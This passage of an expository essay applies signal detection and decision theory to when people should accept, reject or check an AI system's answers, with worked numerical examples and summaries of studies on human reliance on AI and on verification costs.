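High stakes can keep even a weak reviewer useful. If r were 99 instead of 9, the best c for the better model would again be 0. The reviewer would then reduce the loss to about 611, compared with 990 for accepting everything.

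In theory, the best cut-off always rejects some answers, because an answer far enough to the left on a bell curve is almost certainly wrong. Real impressions are coarser, and the reviewer in the first example, who accepted 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, may see only two kinds of answer, "fine" and "odd". A "fine" answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.84/0.50, or 1.68, and an "odd" one has a ratio of 0.16/0.50, or 0.32. With an r of 9, she should reject even the "fine" answers if fewer than 84% of the AI's answers are right, and accept even the "odd" ones if more than about 97% are right. Between those two rates, she should accept the "fine" answers and reject the "odd" ones.

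### When you and the AI disagree

A reviewer who has already formed her own view can split the answers into those she agrees with and those she doesn't, and the two groups have different base rates. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of yes/no questions, she is right about 70%, and their errors are independent. On 1,000 questions, this is what happens:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Share of AI answers that are right |
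|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 630 | 30 | 95% |
| They disagree | 270 | 70 | 79% |

Suppose a woman answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34% of the questions, and the AI is right on 79% of those. Her disagreement is evidence against the AI's answer, with a likelihood ratio of 30/70, but it isn't enough to overcome the prior odds of 9 to 1 that the AI is right. If a wrong answer is equally bad from either of them, she should accept the AI's answer whenever they disagree and she has nothing else to go on. If the AI were 99% accurate, they would still disagree on 30% of the questions, and the AI would be right on 98% of those.

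The 79% is an average that includes questions on which she was only guessing. If she is 95% sure of her answer to another of these questions, and her confidence is calibrated, the AI's contrary answer has only about a 32% chance of being right, so she should keep her own.

Berger and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a signal detection model. Final decisions improve with a more lenient cut-off when the AI is more accurate than the person, and with a stricter one when it is less accurate. In their ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with the person correctly in 21% of cases and incorrectly in 13%, so it was right in about 62% of the disagreements.

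Those datasets also show that questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too, so their errors are not independent. Berger and colleagues looked at what a second person, who had not seen the AI's advice, would have said about the disputed cases. The second person was right in 71% of the cases where the AI was right, but in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. If the errors were independent, the two figures would be the same.

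Shared errors make agreement less reassuring. In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%. If she is right about only half of the questions the AI gets wrong, they are both wrong in 7% of the cases where they agree, up from 4.5% with independent errors.

### Finding out how often the AI is right

All of this depends on π, and the best way to estimate it is to check a random sample of the AI's answers. The sample has to be random because people usually check the answers that seemed suspicious or contradicted their own. In the example above, someone who checked only the answers that contradicted hers would think the AI was right 79% of the time, when the true figure is 90%.

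If she finds no errors in a sample of n answers, the error rate may still be above zero. Call the true error rate q. The chance that n answers in a row are all right is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 30 answers without an error, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 10%, and after 300 that it is below 1%. One error in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

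The approximation is inaccurate for very small samples, but the exact equation still works. Peh and colleagues run an AI five times on each test question to see whether its unaided output would pass. If it fails all five times, they can conclude only that its true pass rate is below 45%. Likewise, a person who starts to trust a chatbot after five good answers can conclude only that its error rate is below 45%.

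The size of the sample should depend on the decision. The reviewer who sorts answers into "fine" and "odd" needs to know whether the error rate is below about 3.4%, because if it is, she can accept every answer when r is 9. About 90 audited answers without an error would be enough. If she writes down her own verdict before looking up the correct answer, she can also use the audit to estimate H and F. But F becomes harder to measure as the AI improves, because 300 answers from a system that is right 99% of the time include only about three wrong ones.

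#### Different questions, different rates

An overall rate can hide large differences between types of question. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 answers are on routine matters and 98% of them are right, while the other 250 are on specialist matters and 66% of them are right. The overall rate is still 90%. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 and an r of 9 who knows only the overall rate will set c at 0 and incur the same cost of 555 as before.

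If she knows the two rates, she can accept all the routine answers and reject all the specialist ones without reading any of them. The 15 wrong routine answers add 135 to her loss and the 165 rejected specialist answers add 165, for a total of 300. Using her judgement as well, with a separate cut-off for each type, reduces the loss only slightly, to 286. This assumes that how convincing an answer looks doesn't already reflect its type. Knowing where an AI is weak can help much more than scrutinising each answer. But the rule of three applies to each type separately, so 300 routine answers without an error are not evidence about the specialist ones.

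#### When the model changes

An audit's results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. When Google's search summaries went from 85% to 91% accurate with a new model, the likelihood ratio that a reader with an r of 9 should require fell from 1.6 to 0.9. This reader had needed some evidence that a summary was right, but could now accept one even with slight evidence against it.

The way people present a task can also affect how often an AI makes mistakes. Peh and colleagues counted how often an AI's work contained a particular fault that a careful person would have removed. On one task, the fault appeared in 9 of 10 runs. When they added six background facts that didn't change what a human would have to do, it appeared in 4 of 10. When they pasted the task in piece by piece, it appeared in all 10. They recommend measuring such rates again after any change to the model or the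 wording.

Without a new audit, people are not good at noticing that an AI has become less accurate. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analysed data from 60 people who used a decision aid that could lose 5 or 10 percentage points of accuracy without warning. Later in the session, people needed a larger loss before they reported a failure if the aid had started at 90% accuracy than if it had started at 75%. Yet a ten-point loss doubles the number of errors for an aid that starts at 90%, and raises it by only 40% for one that starts at 75%.

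Part of the difficulty is statistical. An aid that is 90% accurate averages ten errors per 100 trials, but could easily make seven or thirteen by chance. Even someone who saw every error could not reliably detect a five-point drop in accuracy from 100 trials.

### How well people use base rates

*Base-rate neglect* is giving too little weight to how common something is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) illustrates it with breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers but also flags 10% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women it flags have cancer. Many people, including doctors, put that figure at 80%.

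"Neglect" is often too strong a word, because people tend to underuse base rates in such judgements, particularly when they read them in a written summary, but don't ignore them entirely (*Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*). In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and asked which had more. Sometimes the researchers told people that one side was three times as likely to be correct, and sometimes they paid three times as much for correctly choosing one side. Both cues call for the same shift in the cut-off for choosing a side. People made about three-quarters of the ideal shift for the likelihoods, but only about a third of it for the payments.

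These fractions may not apply to AI answers, but they would matter if they did. At r = 9 and π = 0.9, the shifts for the track record and for the harm of errors should cancel out. A reviewer who made three-quarters of the shift for the track record and a third of the shift for harm would set c at −0.9. She would accept 66% of the wrong answers, and the total harm from her errors would be 666 instead of 555. She would be too lenient because she underweighted the harm of a wrong answer more than she underweighted the AI's track record.

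People also find it hard to ignore nearly worthless evidence. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015) had 112 students study very similar computer-generated figures and then asked which ones they had seen. Their average d′ was 0.13, little better than chance. In some blocks, the researchers told them that 70% of the figures were "old" (previously studied) and advised them to answer "old" whenever they were unsure. With so little ability to tell the figures apart, the best criterion (c) is about −6.4, which amounts to answering "old" every time and being right 70% of the time. The students kept using their impressions and often called old figures new. In a later version, students had studied no figures and so had nothing to remember, but such errors were only modestly less common. A reviewer who cannot judge an AI's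 answers may likewise keep accepting some and rejecting others when she would do better to accept or reject them all.

#### When the AI has a bias of its own

von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when the AI gets base rates wrong too. They gave 46 people lists of vague symptoms and asked whether each patient had a cold, flu or dengue fever. Participants had read that colds are the most common human disease and that dengue is very rare in Europe. They chose a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and could then change their own. Each person worked with two AIs that were both right in half of the cases shown. One had learned from equal numbers of all three diseases. The other had learned mostly from dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often.

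Before they saw any advice, people correctly chose dengue less often than a cold, but they chose flu about as often as a cold. Advice from the dengue-prone AI roughly doubled their odds of choosing dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the other AI. Over the session, they also began to choose dengue more often before seeing its advice, so they seemed to be adopting the AI's mistaken base rate.

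They also became worse at deciding which advice to take. With the balanced AI, they adopted 55% of the right advice that contradicted a wrong first answer and 42% of the wrong advice that contradicted a right one. With the dengue-prone AI, they adopted only 12% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice. The two AIs had the same overall accuracy, but a separate record for each diagnosis would have shown where their errors lay. One weakness of the study is that the researchers invented the patients from a pool with equal numbers of each disease, so ignoring what they had read about dengue would not have been a mistake for participants judging those patients.

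#### Learning from experience

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learn an AI's accuracy from using it only if something tells them when it was wrong. Students answered two-option reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Over the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. The table shows how often it changed the student's mind.

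| Assistant's record | Students learned the right answer each time | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

These figures come from two separate experiments, and the students had felt unsure about the fifth question. Jones and colleagues then ran a version that assigned feedback at random. In this version, the assistant always ended by arguing against a correct answer that the student had felt very sure of. With feedback, the assistant that had always been right won 67% of these arguments and the one that had always been wrong won 21%. Without feedback, they won 38% and 48% respectively, and the difference was not significant.

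It would be unfair to blame the students without feedback for failing to learn. Jones and colleagues had chosen the early questions so that each student had been confidently right about half of them and confidently wrong about the other half. These students therefore could not tell from a disagreement who was mistaken, and many real users can't either.

Even the 61% may be more reasonable than it looks. Suppose a student's past experience with chatbots counts as ten answers, nine of them right. Four wrong answers would then bring the record to nine right out of 14, or 64%. But by the same arithmetic, four right answers should add little to anyone's trust. An assistant that is wrong half the time will get four in a row right about 6% of the time.

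People can also react strongly to a recent error and then forget it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants supervising a programming agent fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed the previous task. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but a single success gives almost no information about an agent's error rate and should not have changed anyone's scrutiny so much.

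#### Rare errors

As AI systems improve, their errors become rarer, and people are more likely to miss rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic result, from Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The same thing happens with simulated baggage screening and mammograms.

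*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's cut-offs shifted far towards answering "nothing there", but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change reliably. For someone looking for wrong answers, "nothing there" means accepting the answer, so this shift makes them more lenient. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, so journals may have favoured striking results, and the true effect may be smaller.

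People should shift in this direction according to the formula for c, so a rising miss rate doesn't by itself show that they are doing anything wrong. Suppose Wolfe's searchers had also raised false alarms on 7% of the empty images when targets were common. Their d′ would have been about 3. If they had wanted only to be right as often as possible, they should have missed about 53% of the targets once these became rare, but they missed 30%. The miss rate is a problem in airports and hospitals because missing a weapon or cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm.

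Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn how rare the targets are. Feedback probably also helped the students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues by showing them the base rate. Feedback will make reviewers of a very accurate AI more lenient, which is an improvement only if they were too strict for the stakes.

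Without feedback, the opposite can happen. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items one at a time. As one category became rarer, people began to put more borderline items into it. A reviewer who never learns which answers were right could react to a better AI by finding fault with answers she would once have accepted. This reversal is common in sorting tasks but doesn't appear reliably in visual search.

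Researchers have had little success helping people catch rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was to insert short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. A manager could do something similar by planting errors among an AI's answers. Reviewers would probably catch more real errors but also reject more right answers, so the manager would need to know r before deciding whether to do it.

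## When is it worth checking before you decide?

A reviewer who is unsure about an answer can *check* it, for example by looking up a source, running the code or asking a colleague, instead of relying only on how the answer looks and the AI's track record. Let k be the cost of the check, in the same units as C_A and C_R, and suppose for now that the check always reveals whether the answer is right. She then makes no mistakes, so checking costs k whether the answer is right or wrong. Accepting without checking costs (1 − p)C_A on average, and rejecting without checking costs pC_R on average.

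Checking is better than rejecting when k < pC_R, and better than accepting when k < (1 − p)C_A. Solving each for p gives two cut-offs:

reject unchecked if p < k/C_R

accept unchecked if p > 1 − k/C_A

Suppose accepting a wrong answer means a loss of 100, rejecting a right one a loss of 10, and checking a loss of 2. A person should then check if the probability that the answer is right is between 20% and 98%, reject the answer if it is lower, and accept it if it is higher.

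| Chance the answer is right | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1 | 2 | Reject |
| 30% | 70 | 3 | 2 | Check |
| 91% | 9 | 9.1 | 2 | Check |
| 95% | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | Check |
| 99% | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | Accept |

Without a check, she would have a single threshold of 91%, so she would accept the answer that is 95% likely to be right and reject the one that is 30% likely. If an easy check is available, she should check both answers before deciding.

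As the check gets more expensive, the two cut-offs move together. They meet when k/C_R = 1 − k/C_A, which is when

k = C_A·C_R / (C_A + C_R)

In the example, this limit is about 9.1, and a check that costs more is never worth buying. The limit is always lower than C_R, however bad a false acceptance would be. Someone who can easily eat something else has no reason to send a doubtful mushroom to a lab, because throwing it away costs less than the test.

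Sometimes checking an AI's answer involves the same step as rejecting it and finding out another way. If the question is whether a shop is open, for example, both mean phoning the shop, so you still have only two choices, accepting the AI's answer or calling.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues reached the same rule for automated systems in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026). They consider an AI system that gets a cheap score for how likely its output is to be right, and can also use an expensive check, which they assume is perfect. If the score is calibrated, the best policy is to reject outputs with low scores, accept those with high scores and pay for the check on the rest. To save money, the score also has to be *sharp*, meaning that it is often close to 0% or 100%. If 90% of the answers in a batch are right, giving every answer a score of 90% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show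 which ones to check.

They tested a version of this policy on small Sudoku puzzles, where an AI proposed one digit at a time. With the slow check on every step, the system solved 44.2% of the puzzles and used 5.32 checks per puzzle. With two cut-offs, it solved 43.1% and used 2.87. With the quick score alone, it solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems they tried, where the quick score was less decisive, cutting the checks from 2.8 to 2 per problem lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 60%.

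### When the check can be wrong

Real checks let some wrong answers through and fail some right ones. Let h be the share of right answers that pass the check, and f the share of wrong answers that pass. If the reviewer follows the verdict, checking costs her

k + p(1 − h)C_R + (1 − p)f·C_A

Comparing this with the cost of rejecting and the cost of accepting gives new cut-offs:

lower cut-off = (k + f·C_A) / (h·C_R + f·C_A)

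upper cut-off = [(1 − f)C_A − k] / [(1 − f)C_A + (1 − h)C_R]

When h = 1 and f = 0, these formulas reduce to the earlier ones. The table uses the same costs as the example (100, 10 and 2), but with a worse check.

| Right answers that pass (h) | Wrong answers that pass (f) | Check when p is between | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% and 98% | 9.1 |
| 90% | 0% | 22% and 97% | 8.2 |
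| 100% | 10% | 60% and 98% | 8.2 |
| 90% | 10% | 63% and 97% | 7.3 |
| 90% | 50% | 88% and 94% | 3.6 |

The range of probabilities where checking is worthwhile hardly changes if the check fails a tenth of the right answers. But if it passes a tenth of the wrong ones, the lower cut-off triples, because most answers near that cut-off are wrong and she loses 100 for each wrong answer she accepts. A perfect check would be worth doing on an answer that is 40% likely to be right, but if the check misses one error in ten, she should reject the answer without checking.

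The last column comes from a short formula. A check is most useful at the old threshold, p*, where accepting and rejecting are equally costly. Working out the saving there shows that a check can be worth buying only if

k < (h − f) × C_A·C_R / (C_A + C_R)

If right and wrong answers pass equally often, h − f is zero and the check is worthless even when it is free.

One check may not be enough to decide, even when it is worth doing. Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right, and it passes a check that passes 90% of right answers (h = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). A pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the odds go from 7:3 to 21:1, or about 95%. Checking is worthwhile between 63% and 97%, so a second check of the same quality is worth doing too. If the answer passes again, the probability rises to 99.5%, which is high enough to stop checking.

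This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026), a study of AI models that check other AI output, concludes that another verifier helps only when it adds information the earlier ones did not. If a second verifier would pass exactly the answers the first one passed, the odds stay at 21:1 and the money spent on it is wasted.

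### What different checks leave unchecked

| Check | Usual cost | What passing shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Seconds to run, but often much longer to prepare the proof | Every step follows from the rules | Whether the theorem is the one intended |
| Test suite | Seconds to run, longer to write | The program gave the expected output on the tested inputs | All other inputs, and whether the expected outputs were right |
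| Looking up a citation | Minutes | The source exists and supports the claim | Whether the source is right |
| Rereading a long argument | Hours | The reader found no gap | Gaps the reader missed, and assumptions nobody wrote down |
| Second expert | Hours of somebody else's time | Another person agrees | Mistakes that both would make |

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a perfect check, because f is practically zero for the statement it receives. But a person or an AI has to translate the theorem into Lean's language first, and the checker can't check whether the translation is faithful. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. Someone who forgets this can get a valid proof of a statement that doesn't mean what they think. A reader who trusts the proof still has to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

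Test suites have a similar but worse weakness because they cover only some inputs. A program can pass every test and still be defective, as in *Looks Fine to Me*.

Checking a citation can mean confirming that the source exists or that it supports the claim. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a court case exists, which is enough to catch invented cases like those that led to the sanctions described earlier. Finding out whether the case supports the claim requires reading it. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) cites an audit by Liu and colleagues of four early AI search engines, in which about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Checking only that the links worked would not have caught these errors.

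Long arguments take a lot of work to check. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), Jiaqi Ma explains that an author has a network of claims, evidence and assumptions in mind and turns it into prose. Each reader who wants to check the argument must then rebuild the network, including assumptions the author never wrote down. Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper, so that readers can check one link at a time. The author would do this work once, and checking would be easier (a lower k) for every later reader.

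Spot checks of a long document provide less assurance than they seem to. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document that is equally likely to contain no false claims or exactly two. Suppose someone checks a random selection of claims and finds nothing wrong. To be at least 80% sure that the document is clean, they must have checked 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. To be at least 90% sure, they must have checked 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. They still have to check at least half of the longer document because the same two errors are spread among more claims.

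#### A measured comparison

Irons, Cooper and colleagues timed three ways of checking in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026). They asked 162 people to judge details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. Overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81% respectively, and these differences were not statistically significant. Combining accuracy with how often each group accepted answers gives approximate values for h and f:

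| What people checked against | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted (h) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | h − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 91% | 26% | 0.65 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% | 0.65 |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% | 0.39 |

The accuracy figures are similar, but the mistakes behind them are very different. If a false rejection counts as 1 and a false acceptance is ten times as bad, the mistakes on 100 such answers would total 85 with the whole article, 69 with the paragraphs and 180 with the AI explanation. Rejecting all 100 unread would total 70. People would probably have been stricter if they had known that false acceptances were so much worse, so each check could achieve a lower total than the one given here.

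### Do people check when it is cheap?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who over-rely on AI are weighing the effort of checking its answers against what they stand to gain. Much early research had instead treated over-reliance as a bias that explanations could not cure. They tested their argument by having 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI named the correct one 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

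The highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, which people could solve themselves without much trouble. On the largest mazes (50 by 50), people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. People given the same route in words ("left, up, right") had to trace it step by step. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it highlighted, and did no better than people with no route.

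Vasconcelos and colleagues made errors almost impossible to miss by turning the route through the maze blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong answer, though the group had only 15 people. In another experiment, they changed the reward but not how hard the answers were to check. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

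These results fit the cut-offs well. A lower k or a higher C_A widens the range in which checking is worthwhile, and people checked more in both cases. But reducing the effort of a check helps only if the check reveals errors. A highlighted route through a maze does this unusually well, since anyone who follows a wrong route will see it hit a wall. The AI explanations that Irons and colleagues tested were also quick to read, yet people who used them accepted 60% of the wrong answers.

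In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could also search the web using a button beside the chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. 82 people consulted a source other than AI on all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots checked less. People checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference.

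The stakes were the same for every question and searching was always equally easy, so the study didn't vary the two things that mattered in the mazes. Its results therefore don't show that people were following habit and ignoring the stakes and the effort of searching. A correct answer also earned only £0.10, which is 29 seconds' pay at the study's hourly rate, so someone who cared only about the money could sensibly have skipped every search.

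The searches weren't very informative either. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions with misleading search results. People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but they chose whether to do so and may have differed in other ways.

The same check is also harder for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists paywalls, unreliable connections, expensive mobile data and a shortage of local reference works as obstacles to verifying AI answers in poorer places. If these raise k from 2 to 10 in the example above, checking is no longer worthwhile at any probability. A person in that position has to go back to a single threshold of 91%, and will make more mistakes than someone who can check more easily but is no better at judging answers.

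### More answers than time

A reviewer with a hundred answers and one free hour can't check everything that falls between her cut-offs, so she needs to know which checks avoid the most expected loss per minute. A perfect check avoids the expected loss from the better of the two unchecked choices, which is the smaller of (1 − p)C_A for accepting and pC_R for rejecting.

Suppose an AI has given the manager of a small charity a figure for a grant application, a date for a newsletter and a summary of a contract.

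| Answer | Chance it is right | C_A | C_R | Expected loss if unchecked | Minutes to check | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant figure | 95% | $200 | $20 | $10 (accept) | 5 | $2.00 |
| Newsletter date | 60% | $5 | $2 | $1.20 (reject) | 1 | $1.20 |
| Contract summary | 80% | $100 | $50 | $20 (accept) | 40 | $0.50 |

She should start with the grant figure, even though the date is the most likely to be wrong and the contract has the largest expected loss. If she has ten minutes, she can check the figure and the date and avoid $11.20 of expected loss.

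If she has 40 minutes, following the ranking leads to a worse choice. The first two checks leave her 34 minutes, which isn't enough to check the contract. She would do better to check only the contract and avoid $20 in losses. Ranking by value per minute works well when each check takes a small part of the available time, but with a few large checks she should compare combinations of checks.

The ranking also gives a more realistic value for k. If her next-best use of a minute would avoid $2 of loss, then k for the contract check is $80, regardless of her hourly wage.

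Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking on 720 answers, half of them wrong. They multiplied the estimated chance that an answer was wrong by how serious the error would be and how easily a reviewer could fix it, then divided by the cost of review, which they treated as equal for all answers in the main test. When there was time to review only 144 answers, almost all the answers chosen by either this ranking or a simple ranking by risk were wrong. But this ranking found about 102 errors that the available evidence could fix, compared with about 43 for the ranking by risk.

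Whether fixability deserves so much weight depends on what happens when a reviewer rejects an answer she can't correct. Park and colleagues gave no credit for finding a wrong answer and withdrawing it. But a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer avoids the full harm of accepting it, even if she doesn't know the right one. Park and colleagues' ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because those tended to be harder to fix, so a hospital or a court should hesitate to copy it.

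In a simulation by Zerhoudi, simulated users with no limit on effort checked 70% of search results. Those with a limit checked 35% and did worse by four percentage points on the study's measure of high-stakes mistakes. Zerhoudi chose the stakes and assumed that a check gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, so the figures illustrate diminishing returns from checking but don't measure them in real people.

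#### When answers are cheap and checks are not

Generating an answer now takes very little effort, and Ma argues that this strains science in two ways. The total work of checking papers must stay within what reviewers can manage, and it grows with the number of papers. The effort of writing a plausible paper also used to discourage some bad ones, so removing it can lower the share of papers that are sound as well as increase their number. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, because careless authors can keep using worse systems as long as plausible papers are rewarded.

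When correct answers become rarer, a larger share of the answers that pass a check are wrong, even if the check's error rate stays the same. In *NOVA* (2026), Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard model an AI that searches for new knowledge, keeps whatever passes a check and trains on it. As it exhausts the easy discoveries, new ones become rarer among its proposals. Suppose the check passes every real discovery and 1% of the invalid proposals. If one proposal in ten is a real discovery, the system keeps about 11 real discoveries for each invalid proposal, but if only one in a thousand is, it keeps about ten invalid proposals for each real discovery.

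In searches of this kind, rejecting a valid solution can also be a serious loss, because the discovery may not turn up again. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) therefore limits the share of valid solutions that an automatic check may reject. Within that limit, the check removes as many invalid solutions as possible before experts see them. One part of the system looks for errors, and another decides whether each supposed error is real and serious. With the system's help, researchers found errors in published papers that the original authors confirmed, and resolved three open conjectures in the Langlands programme, which connects number theory with other parts of mathematics.

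In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) let a program choose among checks. It could use a small AI model at a cost of 0.1, a larger one at 0.2, or a trusted check at 1. It had to accept fewer than 20% of wrong answers and reject fewer than 20% of right ones. On a set of mathematics problems, it met both limits at an average cost of 0.31. A system that always started with the small model cost 0.37 and accepted 77% of the wrong answers without a trusted check. One that always started with the larger model cost 0.34 and accepted 58% that way.

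The program learned to use the small model for about half of the easy problems and a fifth of the hard ones. That choice doesn't fully explain the program's good results, because it also checked whether the AI gave the same answer on repeated attempts, which is useful evidence in itself.

Limits on error rates are convenient when people can't agree on r, but they need adjusting when the share of wrong answers changes. Among 1,000 answers, a limit of accepting 20% of the wrong ones allows 100 false acceptances if half the answers are wrong, but only two if 1% are.

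Both this program and the one by Kiyani and colleagues normally accept high-scoring answers unchecked, but they send a small random share of them to the trusted check. Checking only doubtful answers would never reveal that the scores had become too high. The same is true for a human reviewer, so she should spend some of her checking time on answers that look fine.

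## Do people accept too much or too little?

Someone can accept the right number of an AI's answers and still do badly by accepting the wrong ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate this mistake from accepting too many or too few. They look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define reliance as the share of those cases in which the person takes the AI's answer. They then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often the AI is right in similar cases, and always chooses the better bet.

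Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions with two options each. The AI is right on 80% of the 50 questions where it cites a source and 40% of the 50 where it doesn't. The rational decision-maker accepts the 50 sourced answers and keeps the person's own answers to the rest, which gives 40 + 30 = 70 right answers. Accepting every AI answer gives 60. A real person who accepts 70 of the AI's answers without regard to the sources gets 54.

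She over-relies, since the ideal was to accept 50. If she had accepted the same number but chosen well, taking all the sourced answers and 20 of the others, she would have got 66 right. She therefore lost four right answers by accepting too many and 12 by choosing badly. Guo and colleagues call the first *reliance loss*, which corresponds roughly to a badly placed cut-off, and the second *discrimination loss*, which corresponds roughly to a low d′.

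Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. One, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants accepted more of the AI's answers than the rational decision-maker would have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from poor discrimination, so a general reminder to trust the AI less would not have helped much. In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was far better at it. In almost every version, they did worse than they would have by accepting all of its answers.

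Every law question or review is different, so the data cannot show how often the AI is right in similar cases. The main estimates therefore compare people with an imaginary decision-maker who, in effect, always knows who is right. This exaggerates how much better a real person could have chosen. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which is a fairer standard.

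### People who already have an answer tend to keep it

Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, among them dermatologists, endoscopists and online workers. People adopted the AI's advice in 34% of cases where it correctly contradicted them, and rejected it in 80% of cases where it wrongly contradicted them.

Berger and colleagues compared this with another way of using the same AI. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The table applies the pooled averages to 100 decisions. The person and the AI disagree on about 34 of them, and the AI is right in 21 of those and wrong in 13.

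| Who settles the disagreement | Right AI answers accepted (of 21) | Wrong AI answers rejected (of 13) | Right final answers (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, ignoring the AI | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| An independent second person | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI, every time | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The tie-breaker method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. Berger and colleagues report an overall gain of about 4.5 points, slightly more than these rounded averages suggest. They simulated the method by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI, rather than testing it with live teams.

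The method needs a second person in a fifth to a half of cases. At the average rate of disagreement, it takes roughly eight second opinions to get one more decision right, so the method is worthwhile only if a second opinion costs less than an eighth as much as a mistake. The table also shows that accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have done as well on average, without a second person. But the tie-breaker ensures that a human supports every final decision, which regulators may require in fields such as medicine.

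The tie-breaker's skill also matters. In the datasets that allowed the comparison, a tie-breaker from the most accurate third of participants beat AI advice by 6 to 17 points, depending on the skill of the first person. One from the least accurate third did 1 to 3 points worse than AI advice. Tie-breaking also does 10.4 points better than advice when the AI is right and 11.9 points worse when it is wrong. If those figures stayed the same, tie-breaking would lose its advantage once the AI was right less than about 53% of the time.

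#### What the pooled rates imply

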